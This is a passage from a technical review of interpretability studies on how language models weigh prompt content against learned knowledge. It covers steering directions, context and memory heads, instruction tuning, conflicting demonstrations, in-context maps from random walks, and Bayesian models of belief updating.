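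Minder and colleagues then looked for the choice in the residual stream after layer 16. They trained a direction $u$, a vector of length one, so that exchanging only the component along $u$ between two prompts would exchange their answers. To steer the model without any written instruction, they replaced that component with a fixed number $c$:

$$\tilde h = h - (u\cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at the last position, and $c$ is $6$ for the context answer and $-6$ for the prior answer. The part of $h$ orthogonal to $u$ stays the same, including any information it contains about France or London.

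With this one number set by hand, the fine-tuned model got 83% of pairs right, compared with 95% when it received written instructions. Before the extra fine-tuning, the instruction-tuned model got 73% right using the same direction, far more than it did with written instructions. The direction also worked in the base model when the prompt included ten demonstrations, but without them the model got no pairs right. Fine-tuning therefore probably did not create the direction from nothing. Minder and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma-2 (9B) and Mistral-v0.3 (7B) and found comparable directions in both.

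Steering worked better when the model could copy the answer from the prompt than when it had to reason from a false statement. For $(5+1)/2$, the model can more easily follow a prompt that gives the whole result as 7 than one that states only $5+1=8$. The steering direction may therefore control copying more than whether the model uses a claim as a premise.

### One setting and many heads

A single direction and a large set of specialised heads are compatible because they can do different parts of the work. The direction could specify which source to use, while the heads find and write the answer. A head's query is $W_Q$ times the residual stream, so adding $c\,u$ to the stream adds

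$$c\,(W_Q u)\cdot k_j$$

to the head's score for position $j$, leaving aside scaling and normalisation. Suppose that $(W_Q u)\cdot k_j$ is 0.1 for the false capital and −0.1 for the country's name. Setting $c$ to 6 raises one score by 0.6 and lowers the other by 0.6, which multiplies the ratio of attention between them by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. Setting $c$ to −6 divides the ratio by the same factor. Every later head that responds to $u$ can shift in its own way, so one number could strengthen several context heads while weakening several memory heads.

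This would also explain how a head changes its role between prompts, as in Gemma. It is still a hypothesis, because Minder and colleagues patched whole attention layers and did not trace the direction into individual heads.

It is also unclear whether models use this direction when the prompt doesn't say which source to trust. Steering shows that changing the value along $u$ can change the answer, but models might settle an ordinary conflict without it. Minder and colleagues found that models whose values along $u$ differed more between the two instructions also did better on the task (correlation 0.908), but this evidence, too, comes from prompts with explicit instructions. A more direct test would measure the value on conflict prompts without such instructions, check whether it predicts the answer, and then hold it constant to see whether the context heads still change their attention.

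### What instruction tuning changes

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions to find out whether tuning makes new heads handle the conflict or changes the influence of existing ones. A typical prompt was "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". In another version, a passage elaborated on the false claim with details such as Messi being drafted into the NBA. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model accepted the false claim, followed by the comparison of components.

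| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false sentence accepted, base → tuned | 0.675 → 0.263 | 0.645 → 0.220 | 0.870 → 0.369 |
| False passage accepted, base → tuned | 0.983 → 0.954 | 1.000 → 0.878 | 0.997 → 0.992 |
| Overlap of important heads | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Overlap of the 50 strongest connections | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Change in acceptance without five context heads, base | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.83 |
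| Change in acceptance without five context heads, tuned | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.34 |

Tuning made all three models much less likely to accept a bare falsehood, even though it is meant to make models follow the user. It did little to stop them accepting falsehoods in the passages. The passages' coherence may not fully explain this, because they also repeat the false answer three to five times, which gives any head that copies more occurrences to copy from. The question at the end of each passage probably doesn't explain the high acceptance, since Dotsinski and colleagues found that a question made the prior answer *more* common in GPT-2 small.

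The overlap score is the number of components that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If two lists of ten heads have nine in common, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. The scores for heads range from 0.60 to 0.82, whereas two random lists would seldom score above roughly 0.05. Only two or three heads per family switched between favouring the context answer and favouring the prior one after tuning.

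Tuning changed the connections more than the heads. Pandere and colleagues ranked the connections with EAP-IG and found that base and tuned Qwen share 28 of their 50 strongest, Gemma shares 35 and Llama shares 38. They had decided in advance to call a Jaccard overlap above 0.6 stable and one below 0.3 rewired, which leaves Qwen and Gemma in between. The overlap also depends on how many connections are compared. In all three models it is 0.67 for the top ten, but only 0.35 to 0.47 for the top thousand. The tuned models are better described as having the same heads with partly different connections than as either rewired or unchanged.

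Suppressing heads gives the best evidence that they matter. Pandere and colleagues replaced the outputs of five context heads with their averages, which lowered acceptance of the false sentence by 0.31 to 0.83 in the base models. Suppressing random sets of five heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect on average. Acceptance fell less in the tuned models, but they accepted fewer falsehoods to begin with. Suppression removed 46% of the original acceptance in base Llama and 38% in tuned Llama, 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 95% and 92% in Gemma. The heads were therefore nearly as important to the falsehoods that the tuned models still accepted as they were in the base models. Suppressing five memory heads had smaller effects, raising acceptance by 0.04 to 0.25, and in Llama some random sets had effects at least as large.

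Pandere and colleagues used path patching to check their ranking of ten context heads and ten memory heads in each model, but it adds only limited support. The six correlations were between 0.62 and 0.85. None was individually significant, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.42, so the researchers rely on all six being positive. Even if two signed rankings agreed only on which ten heads favour each answer and were otherwise random, the expected correlation would be about 0.75, so the check mostly supports the division into two groups, not the order of importance within them.

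The scope is also narrow. The models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the analysis required both answers to be single tokens. This requirement excluded every question about book authors and company founders, and 61 to 70% of the remaining prompts concern athletes and their sports. Pandere and colleagues also gave the tuned models plain text instead of their usual chat format, so the acceptance rates may not match ordinary use.

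Within those limits, the results make it unlikely that tuning replaced the main context heads, but they do not show what made the tuned models more sceptical. Tuning may have changed the heads themselves, or it may have changed a signal they receive, such as the value along a direction like the one Minder and colleagues found. Either change would leave the list of important heads largely intact. Pandere and colleagues expect pruning methods developed on base models to carry over to tuned ones. The overlap makes this plausible, but the reversals in Gemma (2B) are a reason to test any such method on passages as well as single sentences.

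### When the image contradicts memory

Models that take images and text face a similar conflict when, for example, a picture shows a blue strawberry. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) asked five such models either what colour the pictured strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. Only 2.5 to 4.8% of heads had a strong effect on the answer. Zeroing the subset that promotes the requested source changed 68 to 96% of correct "red" answers but only 0.8 to 7.5% of correct "blue" ones. They conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a few heads to bring in prior knowledge, whereas Jin and colleagues could push text models almost equally far in either direction. Part of the asymmetry may come from the method, because the wording of each question indicates which source to use and the heads could be carrying that instruction.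 When Lietzow and colleagues instead chose heads by changing the image and keeping the question fixed, zeroing them changed up to 40.6% of the answers based on the image. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, also found heads on both sides in LLaVA-NeXT. The 20 that most favoured the image gave it about 60% of their attention, compared with just under 30% for the 20 that most favoured prior knowledge.

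## One wrong example among several correct ones

The demonstrations in a prompt can also contradict each other. If three follow one rule and a fourth follows another, what the model learned in training may affect which rule it applies. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tried to remove that influence by using tasks that models can't do without demonstrations. Models have no strong prior answer on such tasks, so their errors should mostly reflect how they handle the conflicting demonstrations.

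### Two tasks without a learned answer

In *operator induction*, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. One prompt contains "8 ? 6 = 14", "3 ? 5 = 8", "7 ? 2 = 5" and "9 ? 4 = 13", and ends with the query "6 ? 3". Three of the four examples use addition, which would make the answer 9, but "7 ? 2 = 5" uses subtraction, which would make it 3.

The second task uses invented words. In one prompt, three demonstrations translate phrases that begin with "zandolex" as purple things (a sheep, a scarf and a flower), and a fourth translates such a phrase as "blue hat". The model then has to name the colour in a new "zandolex" phrase.

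Jiao and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and instruction-tuned Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion. Without demonstrations, the models got 32 to 42% of the operator questions right (guessing would give a third) and 3 to 8% of the colour questions. With four correct demonstrations, they got 82 to 99% right on both tasks.

A model can score at chance and still prefer one operator. If the three operators are equally common, a model that always assumes addition would get a third of the questions right, and a stray addition example might mislead it more than a stray multiplication example would. Separate results for each operator would show whether this matters.

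The researchers changed the answer in one demonstration at a chosen position and compared the result with that from the unaltered prompt. With four demonstrations, this gave 720 comparisons for operator induction (60 questions, four positions and three repetitions) and 1,200 for the invented words. The models reasoned in writing before they answered.

One wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58 points in operator induction. Accuracy still fell when the prompt contained seven correct demonstrations and one wrong one.

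In operator induction, when the altered prompt turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the wrong demonstration's rule 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. There are only two wrong operators, so picking one at random would match the wrong demonstration 50% of the time, well below both figures.

### The position of the wrong example

The same change hurt performance more at some positions than at others. Each demonstration is equally good evidence for the rule, so an ideal solver would ignore their order.

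*From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that errors in later demonstrations lower accuracy more than errors in earlier ones. It also measures how compactly a model's activations represent the task after each demonstration. A wrong example disturbed this representation most at the next demonstration, and the disturbance faded as correct ones followed. An error near the end of the prompt has few correct examples after it to counteract its effect. Liu's single "dog" example also had more effect when it was near the question.

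### Both rules early, a preference late

Jiao and colleagues propose that the model first encodes both rules, then tries to resolve the conflict between them in later layers. Their evidence for this order comes from linear probes and the logit lens. For both methods, they replaced the final sum with a question about which operation the symbol represents. These measurements therefore come from a different prompt than the accuracy scores and involve no written reasoning.

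They trained a separate probe for each operator, using 300 prompts with the operator and 300 without it. The prompts with the operator were split equally among those with one, two, three and four demonstrations of it. When three demonstrations showed one rule and the fourth showed another, the probes for both rules read above the baseline. The signals emerged mainly between layers 5 and 20 and then levelled off.

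A probe trained this way detects whether a rule occurs *anywhere* in the demonstrations. Both rules occur, so a positive reading for each is correct. These readings show that the model has registered the wrong example, but not that it treats the two rules as competing answers, or which one it favours.

The logit lens gave almost no probability to either rule until late in the model. In the example that Jiao and colleagues report in most detail, the correct rule ended at 0.39 and the wrong one at 0.22. But when all the demonstrations agreed, the correct rule also stayed near zero until about the same depth, then rose to a peak of 0.62 and ended at 0.53. Those prompts contained no conflict to resolve, so the late rise may only mark the point where a model turns what it has worked out into a word it can output.

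### Vulnerability heads and susceptible heads

Jiao and colleagues also looked for attention heads responsible for each proposed stage. A *vulnerability head* attends strongly to a demonstration and changes its output a lot when that demonstration is wrong. For demonstration $p$, the two parts of the score are

$$A^{(p)}=\frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{t\in D_p}a_{F,t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S^{(p)}=\frac{\lVert o_{\text{corrupt}}-o_{\text{clean}}\rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}}\rVert+\epsilon}$$

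Here $D_p$ is the set of tokens in the demonstration, $a_{F,t}$ is the attention from the last position before the answer to token $t$, and $o$ is the head's output at that last position. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a head's attention to each token in a demonstration averages 0.04, and corrupting the demonstration changes the head's output by half its original length, the score is $0.04\times0.5=0.02$. Average attention and output change correlated only weakly across heads, so the researchers multiplied them. High-scoring heads were mostly in early and middle layers.

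A *susceptible head* supports the correct rule less when one demonstration is wrong. Jiao and colleagues measure this support much as Yu and colleagues did for capitals, by the head's direct contribution to a logit difference. Here, the difference is the logit of the correct operator's name minus the logit of the wrong operator's name. A head's susceptibility score is its contribution on the clean prompt minus its contribution on the corrupted one.

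These heads were mostly in late layers, which is partly an effect of the method. It measures direct contributions to the output, and late heads tend to make the largest ones.

Neither score separates faulty heads from heads that are working properly. Changing "7 ? 2 = 9" to "7 ? 2 = 5" should alter the output of any head that reads the answer, including one the model needs for inferring the rule. A head whose support for the correct rule falls from 2.0 to 1.1 has the same susceptibility score, 0.9, as one whose support falls from 0.8 to −0.1. The first head still favours the correct rule, and some loss of support is reasonable when a quarter of the evidence contradicts that rule.

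### What happens without these heads

Ablation is a better test of whether the heads cause errors. The table shows the relative percentage change in accuracy on corrupted operator prompts after the researchers masked 5, 8 or 10 heads. A relative gain of 10% would raise an accuracy of 70% to 77%, not 80%.

| Model | Vulnerability heads (5 / 8 / 10) | Susceptible heads (5 / 8 / 10) | Random heads (5 / 8 / 10) |
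|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.6 / +4.9 / +8.5 | +10.3 / +8.4 / +8.2 | −0.9 / −2.3 / −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.9 / +0.9 / +1.6 | +1.6 / +1.9 / +1.9 | −0.4 / −2.1 / −4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 / +11.1 / +8.2 | +0.9 / +4.3 / +1.3 | −0.7 / −2.2 / −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.9 / +4.6 / +2.0 | +1.3 / +2.0 / +1.4 | −0.9 / −2.6 / −4.9 |

Masking the chosen heads nearly always increased accuracy, while masking random heads always reduced it, so the scores do identify heads that contribute to the errors. But most of the effects are small. The gain of more than 10% that the paper highlights appears in only two of the 24 results for the chosen heads. Qwen3-4B never gained as much as 2%, and four of the six Llama gains from masking susceptible heads are smaller than the margins the paper reports for them.

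Testing the same ablations on prompts without a wrong example would also help. Llama-3.2-3B got only 83% of those prompts right with four demonstrations and 75% with eight, so the ablations could improve its accuracy for reasons unrelated to conflict.

Susceptible heads seem fairly general across tasks. In Qwen3-4B, ten of the top 20 for operator induction were also in the top 20 for invented words, whereas two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. For vulnerability heads, the two tasks shared only four of the top 20. When Jiao and colleagues chose ten susceptible heads using the invented words and masked them during operator induction, accuracy rose by 3.8% on average across the models. Choosing the ten heads on operator induction itself had no clear advantage, with an average gain of 3.2% by the figures in the table.

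Masking vulnerability heads reduced the variance between positions by 12 to 23%. These heads may contribute to the position effect, but most of it remains without them.

### Two stages or two measurements?

The probes and the logit lens would probably give the same sequence on many tasks without any conflict, because information about the prompt has to enter the model before the model can use it to choose a word. Finding the information early with one method and the word late with another therefore doesn't show that the model has a separate stage for resolving conflicts.

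A further experiment on Qwen3-4B links the two groups of heads. Masking vulnerability heads lowered the susceptibility scores of leading susceptible heads, including head 29 in layer 30 and head 5 in layer 31, significantly more than masking random heads did. The susceptible heads, which come later in the model, therefore seem to depend partly on information that the vulnerability heads carry. This supports a path from the wrong demonstration to the output, but it doesn't show that the model has a separate process for resolving the conflict. The result would look much the same if the later heads simply passed on whatever evidence reached them.

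Jiao and colleagues decided against using activation patching to find susceptible heads. They argue that replacing an early head's output with its output from a clean prompt would remove the conflict, so the head would wrongly appear to help resolve it. This is a fair objection to patching heads one at a time without regard to their order, but path patching could avoid the problem by isolating the late heads' direct effects on the answer.

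The researchers could also test the two-stage account with their existing probes. If the model encodes both rules properly and fails only when it resolves the conflict between them, the early readings should be similar for prompts it gets right and prompts it gets wrong, and the late heads should differ. If the early readings already differ, at least part of the failure happens before the supposed second stage.

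### Do models follow the majority?

The average loss of 16 points from a single wrong example shows that these models do not simply adopt the rule that most demonstrations support, because the wrong example would then have no effect. Most of their answers still agree with the majority.

Models might instead give each rule a probability that matches its share of the demonstrations. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once: LLMs can In-Context Learn Multiple Tasks in Superposition*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) found a rough version of this. They mixed 20 demonstrations each of three or four tasks, such as giving a sum in digits, English, French or Spanish. Large models gave substantial probability to the answers for at least two tasks at once, but the shares were unequal; Llama-3 70B, for example, favoured digits. Among Qwen-1.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger models'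 probabilities were closer to the proportions in the prompt.

In the logit lens results of Jiao and colleagues, the wrong rule had 36% of the two rules' combined final probability, although only 25% of the demonstrations followed it. The 36% is an average, so it may combine prompts on which the model was confidently right with others on which it was confidently wrong. If the models only matched the proportions in the demonstrations, they would never answer with the wrong rule, because they always chose the most probable next token and that rule would have only a quarter of the probability. The wrong example's position or a preference for one operator must sometimes make the wrong rule more probable, or the model may focus on the wrong example while reasoning in writing.

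Results from larger models are mixed. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models ten examples of a hidden rule, warned them that some might be wrong, and asked for the rule as a Python function. One wrong example in ten lowered DeepSeek-V3's success on Caesar ciphers from 50% to 24% but raised GPT-4o's from 68% to 75%. Individual answers can also change when the average does not. DeepSeek-R1 solved 65 of 100 problems with another cipher, Atbash, both with and without the wrong example. However, with the wrong example it failed 15 problems it had solved without it, and solved 15 it had failed. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

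The number of correct examples may matter as well as their share. In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models at least 64 examples of a hidden function and found that performance fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight were wrong. Jiao and colleagues' longest prompts also had one wrong example in eight, but they contained only seven correct ones, whereas a 64-example prompt with the same proportion has 56. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of quantity. *Learning to grok* (2024) provides some evidence that quantity matters in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. One wrong example had no effect on a four-layer model once the prompt was long enough, though a two-layer model was less resilient.

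In the *MIR-Bench* tests, models still performed reasonably well when three-quarters of the examples were wrong. Although the correct examples were outnumbered, they may still have been the largest group that fit a single rule, because wrong answers need not be consistent with one another.

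## Random walks over familiar words

A prompt can also give familiar words new neighbours. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated each prompt by a random walk, which starts at one word and keeps moving to a randomly chosen neighbour above, below, left or right. A prompt might begin "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", and the model then has to continue with a word next to "opera" on the grid, which the prompt never mentions.

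Accuracy here is the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours. Words on this grid have three neighbours on average, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all 16 words would score about 19%. Llama-3.1-8B improved slowly at first, then much faster once the walk passed a certain length. This length was greater for larger grids.

### A map in the activations

To see how the model represents the words, Park and colleagues averaged the residual stream over each word's occurrences in the last 50 tokens. They plotted the averages using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. As the walk got longer, the plot for layer 26 (of 32) came to resemble the grid. Words on a ring gave a similar result. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other in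 layer 26, as they were on the ring.

They measured the match between activations and arrangement with the *Dirichlet energy*,

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and Park and colleagues took this order as a sign that the model first reorganises its representations and then uses them to answer.

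They also tried moving a word on the map by replacing the last word's coordinates on the first two principal components with those of another word. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. On the grid, this happened in 57% of cases, or 68% when they replaced three components, compared with 17% when they changed nothing. They describe the method as rudimentary and claim only that the components have some causal role.

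The model might instead be repeating neighbours it has already seen together. Park and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of an ideal memory, which answers perfectly once the current word has appeared before. With $n$ words and a prompt of length $l$, they put the chance of this at

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$$

or 64% for 50 words and a prompt of 50 tokens. The model's curve had a different shape, so they rejected this explanation. But that rules out only a perfect memory, and a model that copies imperfectly could also improve slowly at first. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reuses the word grid with a more cautious reference line, which marks when copying becomes possible and sets no limit on what a model could learn.

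Another reason high accuracy is weak evidence of a map is that a walk can always step back to the previous word, because neighbours on a grid are neighbours in both directions.

### Days of the week in a new order

Unlike most of these words, days of the week have a learned order that the prompt can contradict, and earlier work had found that language models represent them in a circle. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a shuffled order on a new ring and filled the prompt with random pairs of neighbours from that ring.

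At first, Llama-3.1-8B predicted days that are neighbours in the ordinary week. Those predictions dropped quickly, then faded slowly as predictions that fit the new ring took over. The activations changed less than the answers did. The ordinary week was still the largest source of variation among the days and appeared in the first two principal components, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The energy for the new ring also fell in those two components. Similarly, GPT-J's middle layers still favour the true label when the prompt contains wrong labels.

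### Demonstrations as evidence

Many researchers describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the model starts with some expectation about which rule applies and each demonstration shifts it. For a new rule and an old one, and demonstrations $x_1$ to $x_N$ that are independent once the rule is given,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{old}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{old})}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{new})}{P(x_i\mid\text{old})}$$

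The left side is the log posterior odds. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which come from training. Each term in the sum is a log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one demonstration fits the new rule than the old rule.

This example of off-by-one addition uses invented numbers. Before any demonstration, the odds of "add one to the sum" against ordinary addition are 1 to 1,000. A demonstration such as "1+1=3" is ten times as probable under the changed rule as under ordinary addition. The ratio is finite because ordinary text also contains mistakes. Each demonstration multiplies the odds by ten, so three make the two rules equally likely.

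| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the changed rule | 1:1,000 | 1:100 | 1:10 | 1:1 | 10:1 | 100:1 | 1,000:1 |
| Probability | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

Each demonstration of the new rule adds the same amount to the log odds, but the probability hardly moves at first, rises by 41 points at both the third and the fourth demonstration, and then levels off. An S-shaped learning curve therefore doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. A stronger prior moves the curve to the right, and a demonstration of the old rule subtracts the same amount from the log odds. Because the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, this simple version can't explain why a wrong example does more damage at some positions than at others.

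### A formula for prompts and steering

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to real models. They used yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement, with up to 128 earlier answers that all matched a persona the model normally rejects, such as a psychopathic one. They also steered the model by adding a vector to the residual stream in one layer. The vector is the average activation for answers that match the persona minus the average for answers that don't. Their formula for the log odds of a matching answer is

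$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $m$ is the strength of steering, $b$ is the log prior odds, and $a$ and $\gamma$ set how much steering and demonstrations count. The exponent $\alpha$ makes each further demonstration count for less. The sum in Bayes' rule has no such discount if all the demonstrations are equally informative. Bigelow and colleagues added it because earlier studies had found that predictions improve with prompt length according to a power law.

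The two answers are equally likely when the log odds are zero, which happens at

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With invented values of $b=-6$, $\gamma=1.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, an unsteered model needs 16 demonstrations. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds reduces this to 4, and steering that subtracts 3 raises it to 36. If the model is near the boundary, a small change in steering or in the number of demonstrations can reverse the answer.

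Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved much as the formula predicts. Its probability of a matching answer followed one S-shaped curve as demonstrations accumulated and another as steering got stronger. Steering towards the persona shifted the first curve left, and steering away shifted it right. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change in the prior because it adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt.

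For each model and dataset, the researchers fitted the four constants to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths. They then predicted results at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas and was 0.96 for flipped labels on financial news. Predicting the location of the crossover is a harder test, because many of the probabilities lie on the flat ends of the curves, where they are easier to predict. The correlation for crossover location was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma-2 (9B), and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5 (7B).

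These predictions are good, but they are limited to held-out cases that use the same questions and persona as the fitted ones and differ only in steering strength. The formula doesn't predict how many demonstrations a new task will need, since each task has its own four constants. Berczi, Kim and colleagues found that the formula also fitted how Llama 3.3 (70B) adopted a historical figure's identity from biographical facts, with the crossover at about six facts.

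The additive pattern does not hold under very strong steering, when answers drift towards chance even after many demonstrations. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini. Each fitted value is an average over 100 prompts, so the curve could look smooth even if answers switch abruptly at different lengths in different prompts.

### Copying word pairs

A random walk is unusually easy to continue by copying. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the two words must be neighbours, so an induction head that promotes "bird" after the next "apple" gives a valid answer. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) uses this observation to propose a simpler account of both the accuracy and the map.

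Arditi ranked the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they behaved as induction heads or previous-token heads on repeated random tokens, then zeroed the top heads of each kind. The table gives the approximate accuracy on long walks over the grid.

| Heads zeroed | None | 32 random | 4 induction | 32 induction | 2 previous-token | 32 previous-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 | below 0.60 | 0.30 |

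Both kinds of head clearly matter. Without the top 32 induction heads, the model still scored twice the chance level and kept improving as the walk got longer. Weaker induction heads may account for that, but so might something else. Arditi's claim in a conference abstract that induction circuits can fully explain performance is therefore stronger than these results support.

The map kept its grid shape when the induction heads were ablated but lost it when the previous-token heads were ablated. Arditi's explanation is that previous-token heads record the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. The vector for "apple", averaged over many occurrences, therefore contains a little of each neighbouring word.

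To check whether this is enough, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector $e_i$ and added the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i+\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}e_j$$

Here $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The random vectors showed no pattern, but after this one step their first two principal components formed a clear grid. The cosine similarity between two adjacent words in the middle of the grid rises from about 0 to about 0.4, because each word's new vector includes a quarter of the other's original vector. It stays near 0 for words that are far apart.

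Mixing would also fit the result with days of the week. The vectors for the days start out in the order of the ordinary week, and mixing in a little of each new neighbour would add a second ring without removing the first. But Arditi tested only the grid, and simple copying is harder with the ring prompts because they consist of separate pairs, so the word after a pair's second member is random. For seven days, a head that copied all earlier successors equally would pick a valid neighbour about 64% of the time, unless the model could also tell where each pair begins.

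Arditi acknowledges that mixing doesn't explain why the map appears so late. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, and having more occurrences to average isn't the only reason for the delay, since Park and colleagues drew their maps from only the last 50 tokens. Real heads also transform what they copy, and later layers transform it further.

### Does the model use the map?

Arditi concluded that the map is a by-product. In a blog post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) tested this by removing the three directions in the residual stream that contained most of the map. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing three random directions had no effect. Zeroing 32 copying heads (apparently the previous-token heads) reduced accuracy to 28%, and doing both reduced it to 20%, barely above chance. Ransome concluded that the map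 is part of how these heads contribute to the answer.

The directions matter, but perhaps not because they form a map. An induction head uses the record of the preceding word to find where to copy from, and on Arditi's account that record also produces the map. Removing the directions would therefore damage ordinary copying. Park and colleagues' experiment of moving a word has the same problem. If the coordinates of "bird" help identify the word, giving them to "apple" could make an induction head look up what followed "bird".

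Arditi's ablation of the induction heads is more informative because it cut accuracy by more than half without removing the map. The map alone therefore isn't enough for good predictions. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) offers similar evidence. It reproduces the maps in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models but finds that the models have trouble using them for other tasks.

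### Two arrangements in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that mixed walks on two competing arrangements of words, a 16-word grid with 24 connections and a 16-word ring with 16. They built the prompts from 100-token stretches of these walks and varied the proportion from each arrangement.

The researchers fitted a version of the Bayesian formula in which more complicated arrangements start with lower prior odds. The fitted prior was lower for the grid, and the model learned the ring from less text. They argue that induction heads would not produce this difference, because they collect word pairs in the same way whatever the arrangement. But copying could produce it, because a walk on a ring returns to recent words more often than a walk on a grid, so the current word is more likely to have an earlier successor to copy.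 The grid also took longer to learn when more of the prompt came from the ring, but this may be because such a prompt contains fewer grid pairs.

When the grid and the ring used the same words in equal proportions, principal component analysis recovered both arrangements, in separate sets of directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues think copying cannot easily explain this, because they expect it to produce a single blend. They could have tested that expectation by running Arditi's mixing step on both sets of neighbours at once, but they did not. Their measure of fit, an energy that should be lower for a better match, rose from 0.785 to 0.828 on ring prompts as the ring became easier to see.

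They then intervened on the model using 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt from each arrangement, and both ended on the same word. They copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the first prompt's arrangement. They looked separately at neighbours whose connection to the last word never appeared in the second prompt.

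| Layer | 16 | 26 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the preference transferred | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Logit advantage of neighbours unseen in the second prompt | −2.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The activation used in the last row comes from the *first* prompt, where the connections the model favours could have appeared many times. By layer 30, an induction head could already have copied the answer into that activation, and the patch would carry it over. The last row therefore may not show the model favouring connections it has never seen.

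Steering gives somewhat better evidence for a general signal. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation on ring prompts from the average on grid prompts, multiplied the difference by five, and added it to the activations on new ring prompts. This transferred 45% of the preference for the grid, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length and about zero for a vector computed from shuffled labels. But it helped much less with neighbours missing from the prompt, where knowledge of the whole arrangement should help most. They conclude that copying and inferred structure work side by side. They didn't remove any attention heads, so the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

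A signal for "grid" or "ring" could also work through copying. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built prompts from repeated chunks in which the same token has different successors, so that "c" might be followed by "a" in one chunk and "b" in another. In Qwen2.5 models, some late induction heads learned over the course of the prompt to attend to the successor from the matching chunk. When the researchers zeroed a head that carries information about earlier tokens, in the layer before one of these induction heads, the induction head still attended to successors but mostly without distinguishing between chunks. If Llama does the same with mixed walks, it could identify which arrangement the current stretch follows and copy pairs from similar stretches, without a map of either arrangement.

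### What would separate the accounts

The S-shaped curves can't decide between Bayesian inference and copying, because copying can produce them too. The log odds of two answers equal the difference between their logits, so a head that adds to one logit also shifts the log odds. Suppose that the prior answer starts 6 logits ahead, and that a copying head adds 12 logits to the context answer multiplied by the share of its attention on the demonstrations. If each demonstration draws a tenth as much attention as the rest of the prompt combined, the log odds after $N$ demonstrations are

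$$-6+12\,\frac{0.1N}{0.1N+1}$$

The probability of the context answer is then 0.2% with no demonstrations, 12% with five, 50% with ten, 88% with 20 and 97% with 40. Later demonstrations count for less because they compete for the same attention, which would look like the discount $\alpha$. Steering that adds a constant to the logit difference would shift the whole curve, as Bigelow and colleagues observed. Their formula could therefore accurately describe how evidence changes this model's answers, even though the model only copies. Head ablations help to show which components make the change.

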